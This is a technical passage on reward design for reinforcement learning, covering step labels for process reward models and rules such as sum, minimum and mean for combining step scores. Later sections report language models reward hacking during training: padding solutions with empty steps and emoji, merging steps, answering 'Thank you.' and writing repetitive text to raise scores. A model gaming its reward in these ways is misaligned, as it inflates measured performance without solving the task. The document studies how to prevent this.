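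A high threshold also doesn't protect against confident errors. Suppose the first hundred comparisons happen to favour clips in which the arm moves fast. The reward model may then strongly favour speed and generate thousands of pseudo-labels that confirm this preference. Training on them widens the gap in reward between fast and slow clips, which puts more pairs over the threshold. The pseudo-labels also inflate the scale of the rewards because they never contradict each other, whereas in ordinary comparisons the scale depends on how inconsistent people are. Only new answers from a person can correct the error, and when that person prefers a slow clip, the gradient that narrows the reward gap is close to 1. Park and colleagues saw a slight drop in performance when each training batch contained seven times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, which they suspect came from overfitting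 to the unlabelled data.

One safeguard is to have a reward model label only data it was not trained on. In another of their methods, Konyushkova and colleagues started from rough labels and split the data in half. They trained a reward model on each half, used it to relabel the other half, and repeated this several times. The best agents hardly changed over the rounds, but agents trained on the weaker reward models improved.

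### Choosing which steps to label

An engineer who can get a few more labels may do better by choosing the right steps to label than by improving the guessed rewards for unlabelled steps. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) study how to choose those steps from a fixed set of recordings in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*.

For steps without a label, they use a rule that lies between guessing and a flat zero:

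assumed reward = predicted reward − safety margin, or 0 if that is negative

The margin grows with the model's uncertainty about the step. For a step similar to many labelled ones, the prediction might be 0.7 and the margin 0.1, leaving a reward of 0.6. For an unfamiliar step with the same prediction, the margin might be 0.9, and the reward becomes 0. With high probability, the assumed reward never exceeds the true one, so the agent has no overestimates to exploit. This holds if rewards are a linear function of known features of the situation and action.

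Under similar assumptions, they prove a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible one. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first depends on the recordings and stays the same whatever people label, while the second depends on how uncertain the reward is along the path the best policy would take. Labelling steps far from that path therefore does little to lower the limit, however uncertain their rewards are.

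The SURE method estimates where the best policy would go, since nobody knows that policy in advance. It trains an agent on the current rewards, identifies the recorded steps that appear most valuable, and searches for uncertain steps from which the agent could reach them. It then collects one label, updates the reward model and repeats the process.

In an illustration, an agent must get past an obstacle to reach a goal. Labelling the most uncertain step can waste a label on a corner that no good route passes through. Labelling only steps that lead towards high predicted rewards fails when those predictions are wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that combining the two criteria needed few labels to come close to the performance of full labelling, across several tasks and learning algorithms. Their formulation assumes that each label is the step's true reward, so it doesn't cover cases where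 a person misjudges the step.

### Ten unsafe steps for one good one

Even a labelled step has no reward until someone assigns a number to its label. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated racing car and gave each kind of label a fixed number. In two of the methods they compared, a person labels single steps as good (+10) if the car reaches a new piece of track, unsafe (−1) if it is on the grass or the kerb, or neutral (0) if it is on track it has already covered.

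The car plans by trying many sequences of actions in a learned simulator, adding up the predicted rewards of each without discounting, and carrying out the start of the sequence with the highest total. One good step therefore offsets ten unsafe ones. A plan that stays on the road and reaches three new pieces of track scores 30. A plan that reaches four but spends nine steps on the grass scores 40 − 9 = 31, so the car cuts across the grass. If each unsafe step subtracted 2 points instead of 1, the second plan would score 22 and the car would stay on the road.

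All the plans have the same number of steps, so only the ratio between the rewards matters. A good step is ten times as far above neutral as an unsafe step is below it. The rewards match the +10 and −1 in the score that Kazantzidis and colleagues used to evaluate driving, so they suit an agent meant to score well. But the study also measured how often the car drove on the grass, and for that measure, choosing the ratio means deciding how much safety to give up for speed.

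They found that people's preferences between clips led to better driving than step labels, but they kept the three numbers behind the step labels fixed throughout their comparisons. Their results therefore don't show whether a larger penalty would have kept the car off the grass.

They did vary the numbers in another conversion rule. In their main method, a person compares two clips and also says whether either is unsafe. If exactly one clip is unsafe, the safe one gets a recorded preference of 1. If both are safe, the preferred one gets only 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 1.1 points in total reward, while a target of 1 pushes the difference to be as large as possible, so safety has more influence on the reward.

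In ten test drives per model, this car spent significantly less time on the grass than one trained on ordinary preferences with ties, but it also scored significantly lower. When Kazantzidis and colleagues tried other weights, a higher safety weight led to less driving on the grass. Reducing the weight of ordinary preferences to 0.6 led to slightly more driving on the grass, probably because the car became worse at driving in general.

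In a harder version with potholes, small changes in these weights switched whether the car was better at avoiding grass or potholes. With a weight of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes, it almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the two weights swapped, it avoided the potholes but drove on the grass more often. Lowering a weight from 1 to 0.95 replaces a target of the largest possible difference with a target of 2.9 points.

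The weights sometimes interacted. After the researchers added other cars and lowered the weight for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

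## Correctness labels for the steps of a mathematical solution

Process reward models score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only its final answer, so they are trained on labels for the steps. A step is usually either right or wrong, which makes 1 and 0 the obvious labels, but the engineer still has to decide how to count a correct step that leads nowhere and what to do with the steps after a mistake. Labelling by hand is also expensive, so many developers count how often a model reaches the right answer from each step, and then need another rule to turn the counts into labels.

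### How people labelled PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset collected at the AI company OpenAI, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. A version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line, and people labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one route. To qualify for most of the work, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

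The instructions defined a neutral step as one that is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. Elsewhere in the paper, neutral means ambiguous, as when a step is subtly misleading or is valid but a poor suggestion. The same label could therefore cover both harmless and doubtful steps. Lightman and colleagues kept neutral steps separate so that they could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative. That decision made little difference in their tests.

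In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point. The solution continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every option was negative, the labeller could write a step instead. This avoided judging steps that follow a mistake, but solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

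The researchers also chose which solutions people saw. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, they picked solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest reward model, since the model must have mis-scored at least one step in each. In this phase, 13.2% of solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase, but 74.1% of the steps were still correct because a wrong solution usually starts with several correct steps.

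Lightman and colleagues compared kinds of label by training small reward models on identical sets of solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. The large model counted a step as wrong if it gave the negative label a probability above 20%, a low threshold chosen because the model slightly favoured positive labels. One small model learned from step labels up to the first mistake, another from the large model's label for the whole solution, and a third from a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best for choosing among 500 solutions to a problem. The final-answer check worked worst, partly because it rewards solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

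### Steps after the first mistake

An engineer can leave the steps after a mistake unlabelled, mark them all as wrong, or have each one judged separately. In an example from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model has to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, and it wrongly treats 481 as prime (481 is 13 × 37). The labels below illustrate the three options and do not come from the paper.

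| Step | Left unlabelled | All wrong | Judged afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10101 = 3 × 3367 | right | right | right |
| 3367 = 7 × 481 | right | right | right |
| 481 is prime | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| The largest prime factor is 481 | – | wrong | unclear |
| 3 + 481 = 484 | – | wrong | right |

If later steps have no label, the reward model learns to answer one question: is this step right, given that everything before it was right? Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write this as a probability for the position of the first mistake. If the model gives step t a probability rₜ of being right, then

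P(first mistake at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

Training raises the calculated probability that the first mistake is at the step a person marked. If the first three steps have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the first mistake is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 50%. The scores for steps 4 and 5 don't enter the formula, so training doesn't control them.

Labeling every step after the first mistake as wrong teaches the model to judge whether the solution so far is free of mistakes. It learns to give a low score to a correct addition such as 3 + 481 = 484 if an earlier step was wrong. A ten-step solution with a mistake at step 3 also gets eight negative labels instead of one, and the extra ones are all in steps 4 to 10. The model could therefore lower its loss by giving late steps lower scores in general.

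Judging each step separately teaches the model whether a step is valid by itself, and gets more labels from each solution. But the ten-step solution might then have nine right steps out of ten, which looks good if the scores are later averaged. It is also hard to say whether a step is "right" if, like the fourth one above, it follows from the earlier steps but is false. Gadetsky and colleagues stop at the first mistake because of this ambiguity. Lightman and colleagues did so for more practical reasons. Labelling a wrong solution only up to its first mistake takes about as much work as finding out that it is wrong, which kept their comparison of step labels with whole-solution labels fair.

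### Counting successes from each step

Automatic labelling needs only problems with known answers. For each step, the system takes the solution up to the end of that step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of these continuations reach the right answer. Researchers call this method Monte Carlo estimation.

Suppose that eight continuations from each of five successive steps give 8, 6, 2, 1 and 0 successes. The simplest conversion rule uses the fraction of successes as the label. Another calls a step right if the fraction is above a threshold. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, instead compare each fraction with the one before it:

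relative progress = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

A step counts as correct if the model's success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. For the first step, the rate before it is the model's success rate when given only the problem. That rate can't exceed 1, so a first step followed by eight successes in eight attempts always counts as correct.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | First mistake |
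|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Fractional label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | none named |
| Binary label, threshold 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | step 5 |
| Binary label, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | step 3 |
| Relative progress | ≥ 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Binary label, relative progress of at least 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | step 2 |

With the same counts, the first mistake is at step 5, step 3 or step 2, depending on which of the three rules the engineer uses. If the engineer also drops every step after the first mistake, the solution has five, three or two labels left, respectively.

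Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the earlier rate instead of dividing by it. In the terms used for COACH, the success rate is the value of a position with the continuing model as the policy, and the difference estimates the step's advantage. The differences for steps 2 to 5 are −0.25, −0.5, −0.125 and −0.125. A rule that accepts anything down to −0.3 rejects only step 3. It accepts step 5, from which no continuation succeeded, because the success rate before that step was already only 0.125. A rule that accepts anything down to −0.5 rejects no steps.

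Eight continuations are also a small sample. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem after a correct step. There is then a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the threshold of 0 labels the step wrong. With 64 continuations, that chance falls to 4%. But if the model has a 5% chance of recovering from a wrong step, using 64 continuations labels that step right 96% of the time. Adding continuations makes the estimated success rate more precise, but that rate doesn't establish whether the step was correct.

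### What the Qwen team found

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem while building reward models for Qwen, Alibaba's language models (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). They took about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight continuations from every step. To avoid confusing the reward model, they dropped all the steps after the first one from which no continuation reached the known answer.

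They tested the reward models in two ways. In best-of-N selection with N = 8, the reward model chooses one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the percentage of the chosen solutions that have correct final answers. ProcessBench is a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, if there is one. It measures how often a reward model finds that mistake in a flawed solution and how often it finds none in a correct one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, so a model has to do well on both to score highly.

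In a first trial, reward models trained on fractional labels and on binary labels both had an F1 of 40.2, well below the 56.5 of one trained on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues then compared sources of labels more closely by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, from an older public dataset (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
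| Counts, from their own solutions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the 6.4-point difference in F1 comes from the labels. The human labels came with different solutions, but the model trained on them scored highest with the fewest samples. Although these labels covered only MATH problems, their advantage carried over to harder competition problems. On the hardest set, Omni-MATH, the model trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 95% of the correct solutions but found the mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones.

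Best-of-8 selection ranked the last three rows in the opposite order, but the differences were small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so accepting a flawed solution that happens to end correctly doesn't lower a reward model's score, and rejecting one can.

### Future success and present correctness

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a count of successes measures how likely a solution is to reach the right answer, while a process reward model is supposed to judge whether a step is correct. The two often differ, because a capable model can repair a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. The label therefore depends on which model continues the solution, which has no bearing on whether the step is correct.

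When the researchers checked solutions by hand, they found that many reached the right answer through flawed steps, especially on harder problems. ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's counts found the mistake in 1.2% of them, while the same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

A step's prospects are still useful to know. Zhang and colleagues point out that they may be better than correctness for guiding a search, when a system has to choose which partial solution to continue. A correct step can still lead to a dead end. The count causes trouble mainly when an engineer records it as a judgement of whether the step is correct.

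To fix this, they had a larger Qwen model judge every step and kept a solution only if the judge and the counts agreed on where the first mistake was. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. The reward model trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the whole set. The final 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5. It also found the mistake in 56.0% of the 259 solutions with right answers.

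### Fractions, thresholds and relative progress

Zhang and colleagues compared fractional and binary labels on 3 million samples, and again on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. The two kinds of label performed about equally before filtering, but binary labels did much better on both tests afterward.

The worked example suggests why. Suppose the judge and the threshold of 0 both place the first mistake at step 5, so the solution stays in the data. Both methods then support step 4's binary label of 1, but its fractional label is still 0.125. Filtering removes solutions whose binary labels look wrong, but it doesn't change the fractions in the solutions that remain. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that low fractions on correct steps make it harder for the model to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, and that eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the fraction.

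They then raised the threshold for a binary label from 1/8 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8, using the 3 million unfiltered samples. Results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend labeling a step correct if even one continuation succeeds. With a high threshold, correct steps in hard problems get labeled incorrect, because few continuations succeed even from a correct step.

Relative progress avoids this problem by adjusting for difficulty. If one continuation in eight succeeds both before and after a step, the ratio of the two success rates is 1 and the step passes, though a threshold of 0.5 on the success rate would reject it. But the ratio is sensitive to noise. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 80%, estimating the rate from eight continuations before the step and eight after it gives a ratio below 0.8 about 17% of the time. Zhao and colleagues use 32 to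 128 continuations, with the most for the hardest problems.

They compared the rules by training versions of GenPRM, a reward model that reasons in words and runs code before judging a step. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench for a single verdict on each step and for eight combined.

| A step counts as right if | One verdict | Eight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| any continuation succeeds | 73.2 | 78.5 |
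| relative progress is at least 0.1 | 73.5 | 78.7 |
| relative progress is at least 0.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| relative progress is at least 0.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| relative progress is at least 1 | 72.3 | 79.0 |
| the success rate falls by no more than 0.3 | 74.1 | 80.2 |

Requiring a ratio of at least 1 probably did badly because a step that changes nothing will often have a ratio just below 1 by chance. Such steps include many that PRM800K's labellers would have called neutral.

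The differences are small, even though the rules can disagree widely about a single solution. This may be partly because Zhao and colleagues also discarded any solution with a label that disagreed with a language-model judge, which removed about 51% of the data. The surviving labels matched the judge's under every rule, so the choice of rule mostly affected which solutions survived. Zhao and colleagues also compared thresholds on the benchmark they used for their main results, which may slightly favour the winning threshold.

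### Correcting noisy counts

Xie and colleagues directly measured how well counts match human labels. They had seven models continue solutions from PRM800K's test set and called a step right if any continuation succeeded. Depending on the model, these labels agreed with human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Larger models weren't reliably better. Labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for a general model with 32 billion.

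The first correction deals with wrong steps that the model later repairs. A language model judges whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question, and counts the continuation as a failure if it does. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with people rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%.

The second correction happens during training. After training a reward model on the corrected labels, Xie and colleagues compare each label with the model's score for the step. If the two differ by more than a set limit, the score replaces the label. With a limit of 0.3, a step labelled 0 but scored 0.6 is relabelled 0.6, while a step labelled 0 and scored 0.2 keeps its label. They then retrain the model and repeat the process with limits of 0.2 and 0.1.

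| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Repaired mistakes counted as failures | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Labels also revised during training | 57.4 | 75.9 |

When a model revises its own labels, a confident error can reinforce itself, as with SURF's pseudo-labels. Xie and colleagues argue that when a label and the model's score strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong, since few bad labels remain after the first correction. Their own measurements make that doubtful, because about three in ten labels from the model that supplied their training labels still disagreed with people's. The revisions nevertheless helped on ProcessBench, where people had marked the mistakes. The gain was smaller for choosing among eight answers, since picking the most common one already gave 75.8% accuracy.

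Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep the counts but train the reward model to say how far to trust its prediction. For each step, their BetaPRM predicts an average success rate μ and a concentration κ, which together define a probability distribution over the true success rate. A high κ means that the model expects the true rate to be close to μ. Training makes the observed count, such as 12 successes out of 16, as probable as possible under this distribution. The uncertainty of a prediction is

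σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

Two steps with the same μ of 0.75 can therefore deserve different treatment, because σ is 0.22 when κ = 3 but only 0.05 when κ = 74.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images, choosing among 16 solutions to each. They averaged μ over a solution's steps and subtracted a penalty for steps with a high σ. Across four base models, accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with a reward model trained on the fraction alone. Both the training and the way of choosing a solution differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The uncertainty also lets a system stop generating solutions once one is clearly ahead, which cut the generated text by up to 33.57%.

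BetaPRM corrects for the noise in a small sample, but it still estimates the chance of future success. If a model nearly always recovers from a certain mistake, BetaPRM can learn to confidently give the mistaken step a high score.

### Training without step labels

Gadetsky and colleagues locate the first mistake in a solution without human labels or known answers. For each position where the first mistake might be, they write a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the mistake. They then compute the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to those signs. The position with the highest probability is the model's prediction of the first mistake.

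Judging several solutions together makes the guesses more reliable, because the model can use earlier ones as examples. But it also allowed the joint score to become very high when every solution got the same label, regardless of where the mistakes were, and the researchers had to correct for this. They then trained a reward model, uPRM, to choose positions with high joint scores.

Gadetsky and colleagues used the solutions in PRM800K but not its labels. On ProcessBench, uPRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same base model judging solutions one at a time. When choosing among eight solutions, it performed about as well as reward models trained on labelled steps. They also trained language models using uPRM's scores as rewards, and found less reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure) than with a reward model trained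 on PRM800K's human labels.

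## Combining step scores by product, minimum or sum

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. To pick the best of several solutions, or to train a model to write better ones, an engineer has to combine those scores. Suppose solution A has three sound steps, each scored 0.8, while solution B has seven steps, each scored 0.9, and one error scored 0.1.

| Way of combining | Answer A | Answer B |
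|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Answer B has the higher sum, although it contains the only error. The two means are equal, and A is ahead on the other three measures. (The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product.)

If the reward model's labels stop at the first mistake, each score estimates the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are, so the product of the scores estimates the probability that the whole solution is right. But small doubts about harmless steps compound, so thirty trivial steps at 0.98 each give a product of 0.55. The minimum avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish one error from five. The geometric mean corrects for length but lets good steps dilute a bad one. With twenty more steps at 0.9, answer B's geometric mean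 would be 0.83, higher than A's.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues tested the product and the minimum by using their large reward model to select one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. They tested each rule twice, once counting neutral labels as positive and once as negative. The table shows how often the selected solution had the right final answer.

| | Product | Minimum |
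|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst of these differ by four problems out of 500. Lightman and colleagues used the product, counting neutral steps as positive, for the rest of their work. They noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. They didn't test a sum or a mean.

Gadetsky and colleagues chose among eight solutions using either the product of the step scores or the score of the last step alone. For solutions written by three language models, average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the two methods.

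Two rules can be similarly accurate but choose different solutions. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, kept the solutions and their scores fixed and changed only the rule. With a Qwen reward model choosing among 32 solutions, the product and the geometric mean each got 447 of 500 grade-school problems right. On 500 harder problems from MATH, the product got 372 right and the geometric mean got 369. But they picked different solutions to 121 of the easier problems and 216 of the harder ones. In most of those cases both solutions had the right answer, so a test that checks only final answers would miss most of the differences.

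Zheng also replaced one solution in the pool with a copy of another that had a single step deleted. Deleting a step tends to raise the product because it removes a factor that is usually below 1. The replacement changed the choice more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all 14 combinations of reward model and problem set, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. For the Qwen reward model, the gap was at most about two points and could be due to chance.

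*Grounding the Score* (2026) tried five rules for choosing among eight solutions to problems with images. The geometric mean was always the best or nearly the best, and the paper's method improved results by about as much whichever rule was used.

Many researchers choose how to combine step scores by convention. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for reward models trained as classifiers and the minimum for those that give real-valued scores, because earlier papers did. Multiplying scores that can be negative also creates a practical problem, since two bad steps would give a positive product.

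### What a sum teaches a model to write

Training on step scores changes the model that writes the solutions, while using the scores only to choose among solutions does not. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that most methods for training on process reward models maximise the total score.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen model on MATH problems, adding the sum of its step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. The model ended up less accurate than one trained on the final-answer reward alone, because it had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. One solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then continued with single words and an emoji that scored between 0.12 and 0.20, for a return of 146.42. Every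 step had a positive score, so even useless steps raised the total. The model therefore gained by making the solution longer, as it would with a positive constant reward on every step of an episode.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their reward model, trained on PRM800K, can give wrong steps negative scores, so nonsense doesn't automatically add to the return. But they show that a sum can still reward the wrong part of a solution. In an answer from their training data, the first three steps only plan the work, and the other six carry it out and contain mistakes. The return at each step is the undiscounted sum of that step's score and all later ones.

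| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Return | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

If we ignore the baseline and the KL penalty, training makes steps with positive returns more likely and the rest less likely. In this example, it makes the three planning steps more likely and all six working steps less likely, including the two sound ones. Planning steps score high because they are easy to get right, so the model learns to stop after describing how it would solve the problem.

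### The minimum as a return

Cheng and colleagues call their alternative PURE. If step w has the lowest score in an answer of n steps, the return at step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one therefore gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. Existing training code adds up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues keep the sum and transform the scores first:

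rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The fraction is a softmax weight, so the weights in an answer add up to 1. The lowest score gets the largest weight. As the temperature T approaches 0, all the weight shifts to the lowest-scoring step and the total approaches the minimum. As T grows, the weights become more equal and the total approaches the mean. For answer B in the opening example, the total is 0.10 at T = 0.1 and 0.71 at T = 1, compared with a mean of 0.8. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1 in their main experiments.

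In the nine-step answer above, the transformation makes every return negative even at T = 1, so the planning steps no longer gain from being in a bad solution. The lowest return is −0.32 at step 5, where the first mistake occurs.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
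|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% after 80 training steps |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on the sum collapsed at about step 25, whether or not the model also received some rewards for correct answers. Runs that used the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. These results are less precise than they look, because the scores for the other trained models come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. The paper also gives the minimum an average of 49.3%, but its five individual results average 48.3%. If 48.3% is correct, step scores did as well as rewards for correct answers, but no better. They still reached the same accuracy on MATH problems with about 30% as many training steps.

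Most of the improvement from adding correct answers came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. But the combination also did best on the two other Qwen models that the researchers trained.

### When the model changes the number of steps

Using the minimum removes the direct reward for extra steps, but other parts of the training rule can make length matter again. Training usually subtracts a baseline from each answer's reward, based on how well the model's other answers to the same problem did. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average reward per step in those other answers from the reward for every step, so an answer with more steps has the baseline subtracted more times.

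If the transformed rewards of two answers both total 0.6, subtracting a baseline of 0.1 per step leaves a two-step answer with 0.4 and a five-step answer with only 0.1. The model learned to write everything as one step by leaving out the blank lines that marked where steps ended. The reward model then gave the whole solution a single score, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a per-token baseline (a token is a word or part of a word), scaled by the maximum permitted length instead of the answer's own length.

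*ExpRL* (2026) reports a similar change. After training on step rewards together with a length penalty, many of the model's responses contained one step marker or none. Without the length penalty, the number of markers stayed much more varied. The paper therefore attributes the change to the combination of the two, not to step rewards alone.

Taking the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on step scores alone, the rate of correct answers dropped sharply at about training step 270 while the reward from step scores rose. The model had started to answer problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The reward model scores each step from the text before it, so the score can't reflect whether a solution follows. The minimum doesn't help because an answer of one harmless sentence has no low-scoring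 step. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

Even that combination failed in another run where the researchers doubled the step rewards. Training collapsed at step 365, after long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the check on the final answer. Repeating a sound step doesn't lower the minimum step score, and the reward model hadn't learned to penalize repetition.

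### A mean that rose while accuracy fell

Averaging the step scores seems to solve the length problem, since adding steps doesn't automatically raise the mean. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the mean with the minimum on multiple-choice medical questions. They trained models on the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers. For each question, the model wrote 32 answers, and a medical process reward model gave every step a probability of being correct. An answer's reward was its lowest step score, or zero if a program couldn't extract a final choice from it.

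The researchers then replaced the minimum with the mean and kept everything else the same. Both versions trained on MedQA questions with five options.

| Reward | Final reward | Accuracy compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.73–0.75 | 8.5 points higher |
| Mean | close to 1.0 | 0.9 points lower |

The model trained on the mean had almost no room left to improve its mean score. Fan and colleagues attribute this to dilution. In the opening example, B's mean is 0.8. If the model adds seven more steps with scores of 0.9, the mean rises to 0.85, although the error is still there. The minimum stays at 0.1 until the model corrects the error or leaves it out.

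This is a cleaner comparison than the one in PURE, because each answer gets a single reward in both versions and only the way of calculating it changes. But it covers only one set of questions and one reward model, and the mean-based version's accuracy only eventually fell below its starting point. The two final rewards aren't directly comparable, since the minimum of several scores is never higher than their mean. The clearest evidence of reward hacking is that the mean-based reward rose while accuracy fell.

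### Sums and means that worked

A sum can work if the engineer changes what counts as zero. Gao and colleagues tested two corrections to the rewards that had led their model to pad its solutions. The first, called Clip, replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Good steps now earn 0 and weak ones earn a negative amount, so extra steps can't raise the total. With η = 0.8, answer A totals 0 and answer B totals −0.7, which puts the sound answer ahead. The second correction, Delta, uses differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most scores cancel when the training code adds them up. Both corrections made training stable across several models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

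*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) also uses differences. It rewards each step by the change in the model's success rate, because the rate is never negative and can't punish a useless step. Most steps leave the rate unchanged, so the method gives a step part of the credit for a change that comes soon after it.

Averages are in use too. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, combines a score for the whole run with the mean of its step scores, so that a longer run earns nothing extra. The paper gave the step scores a weight of 2 before training and tried no other value. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method that gives each solution

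λ × mean step score + (1 − λ) × correctness

where correctness is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Padding can raise only the first part, so the weight λ limits how much a model can gain from it.

PURE's temperature test also gives some support to rewards closer to a mean. At T = 1, a low score still counts for more than a high one, but the difference is much smaller than under a strict minimum. On a different Qwen model, with some correct answers included, average accuracy after training was 42.8% at T = 1, 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 0.01, compared with 38.6% for the original model. These runs lasted only 230 steps, so they don't show whether hacking would have appeared later.

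Liu and colleagues object to giving a whole solution one reward, because sound early steps are then penalized for a later mistake. PURE's return has much the same effect, since it gives every step before the worst one the worst step's score. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the earlier steps led the model into the mistake. Liu and colleagues instead use the reward model only to find the first mistake, and give a wrong solution a single reward at the end of its correct part, fixed regardless of how many correct steps came before. Liu and colleagues report better results than with the averaging method or with final-answer rewards alone.

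One experiment suggests that the early steps are worth keeping. A model made 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. On eight problems that it failed every time, it found a correct solution when it restarted from the correct part of a failed attempt. But it made 32 new attempts from each such part, so some of these successes may have come from the extra attempts.

### Why selection can hide what training reveals

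Selection is limited to solutions that an unchanged model has already written. A sum would rank Gao and colleagues' padded solution very high, but an ordinary model is unlikely to write one like it. Training makes high-scoring solutions more common, and the next round starts from the changed model. A pattern that scores slightly too high can therefore spread until it dominates the model's answers.

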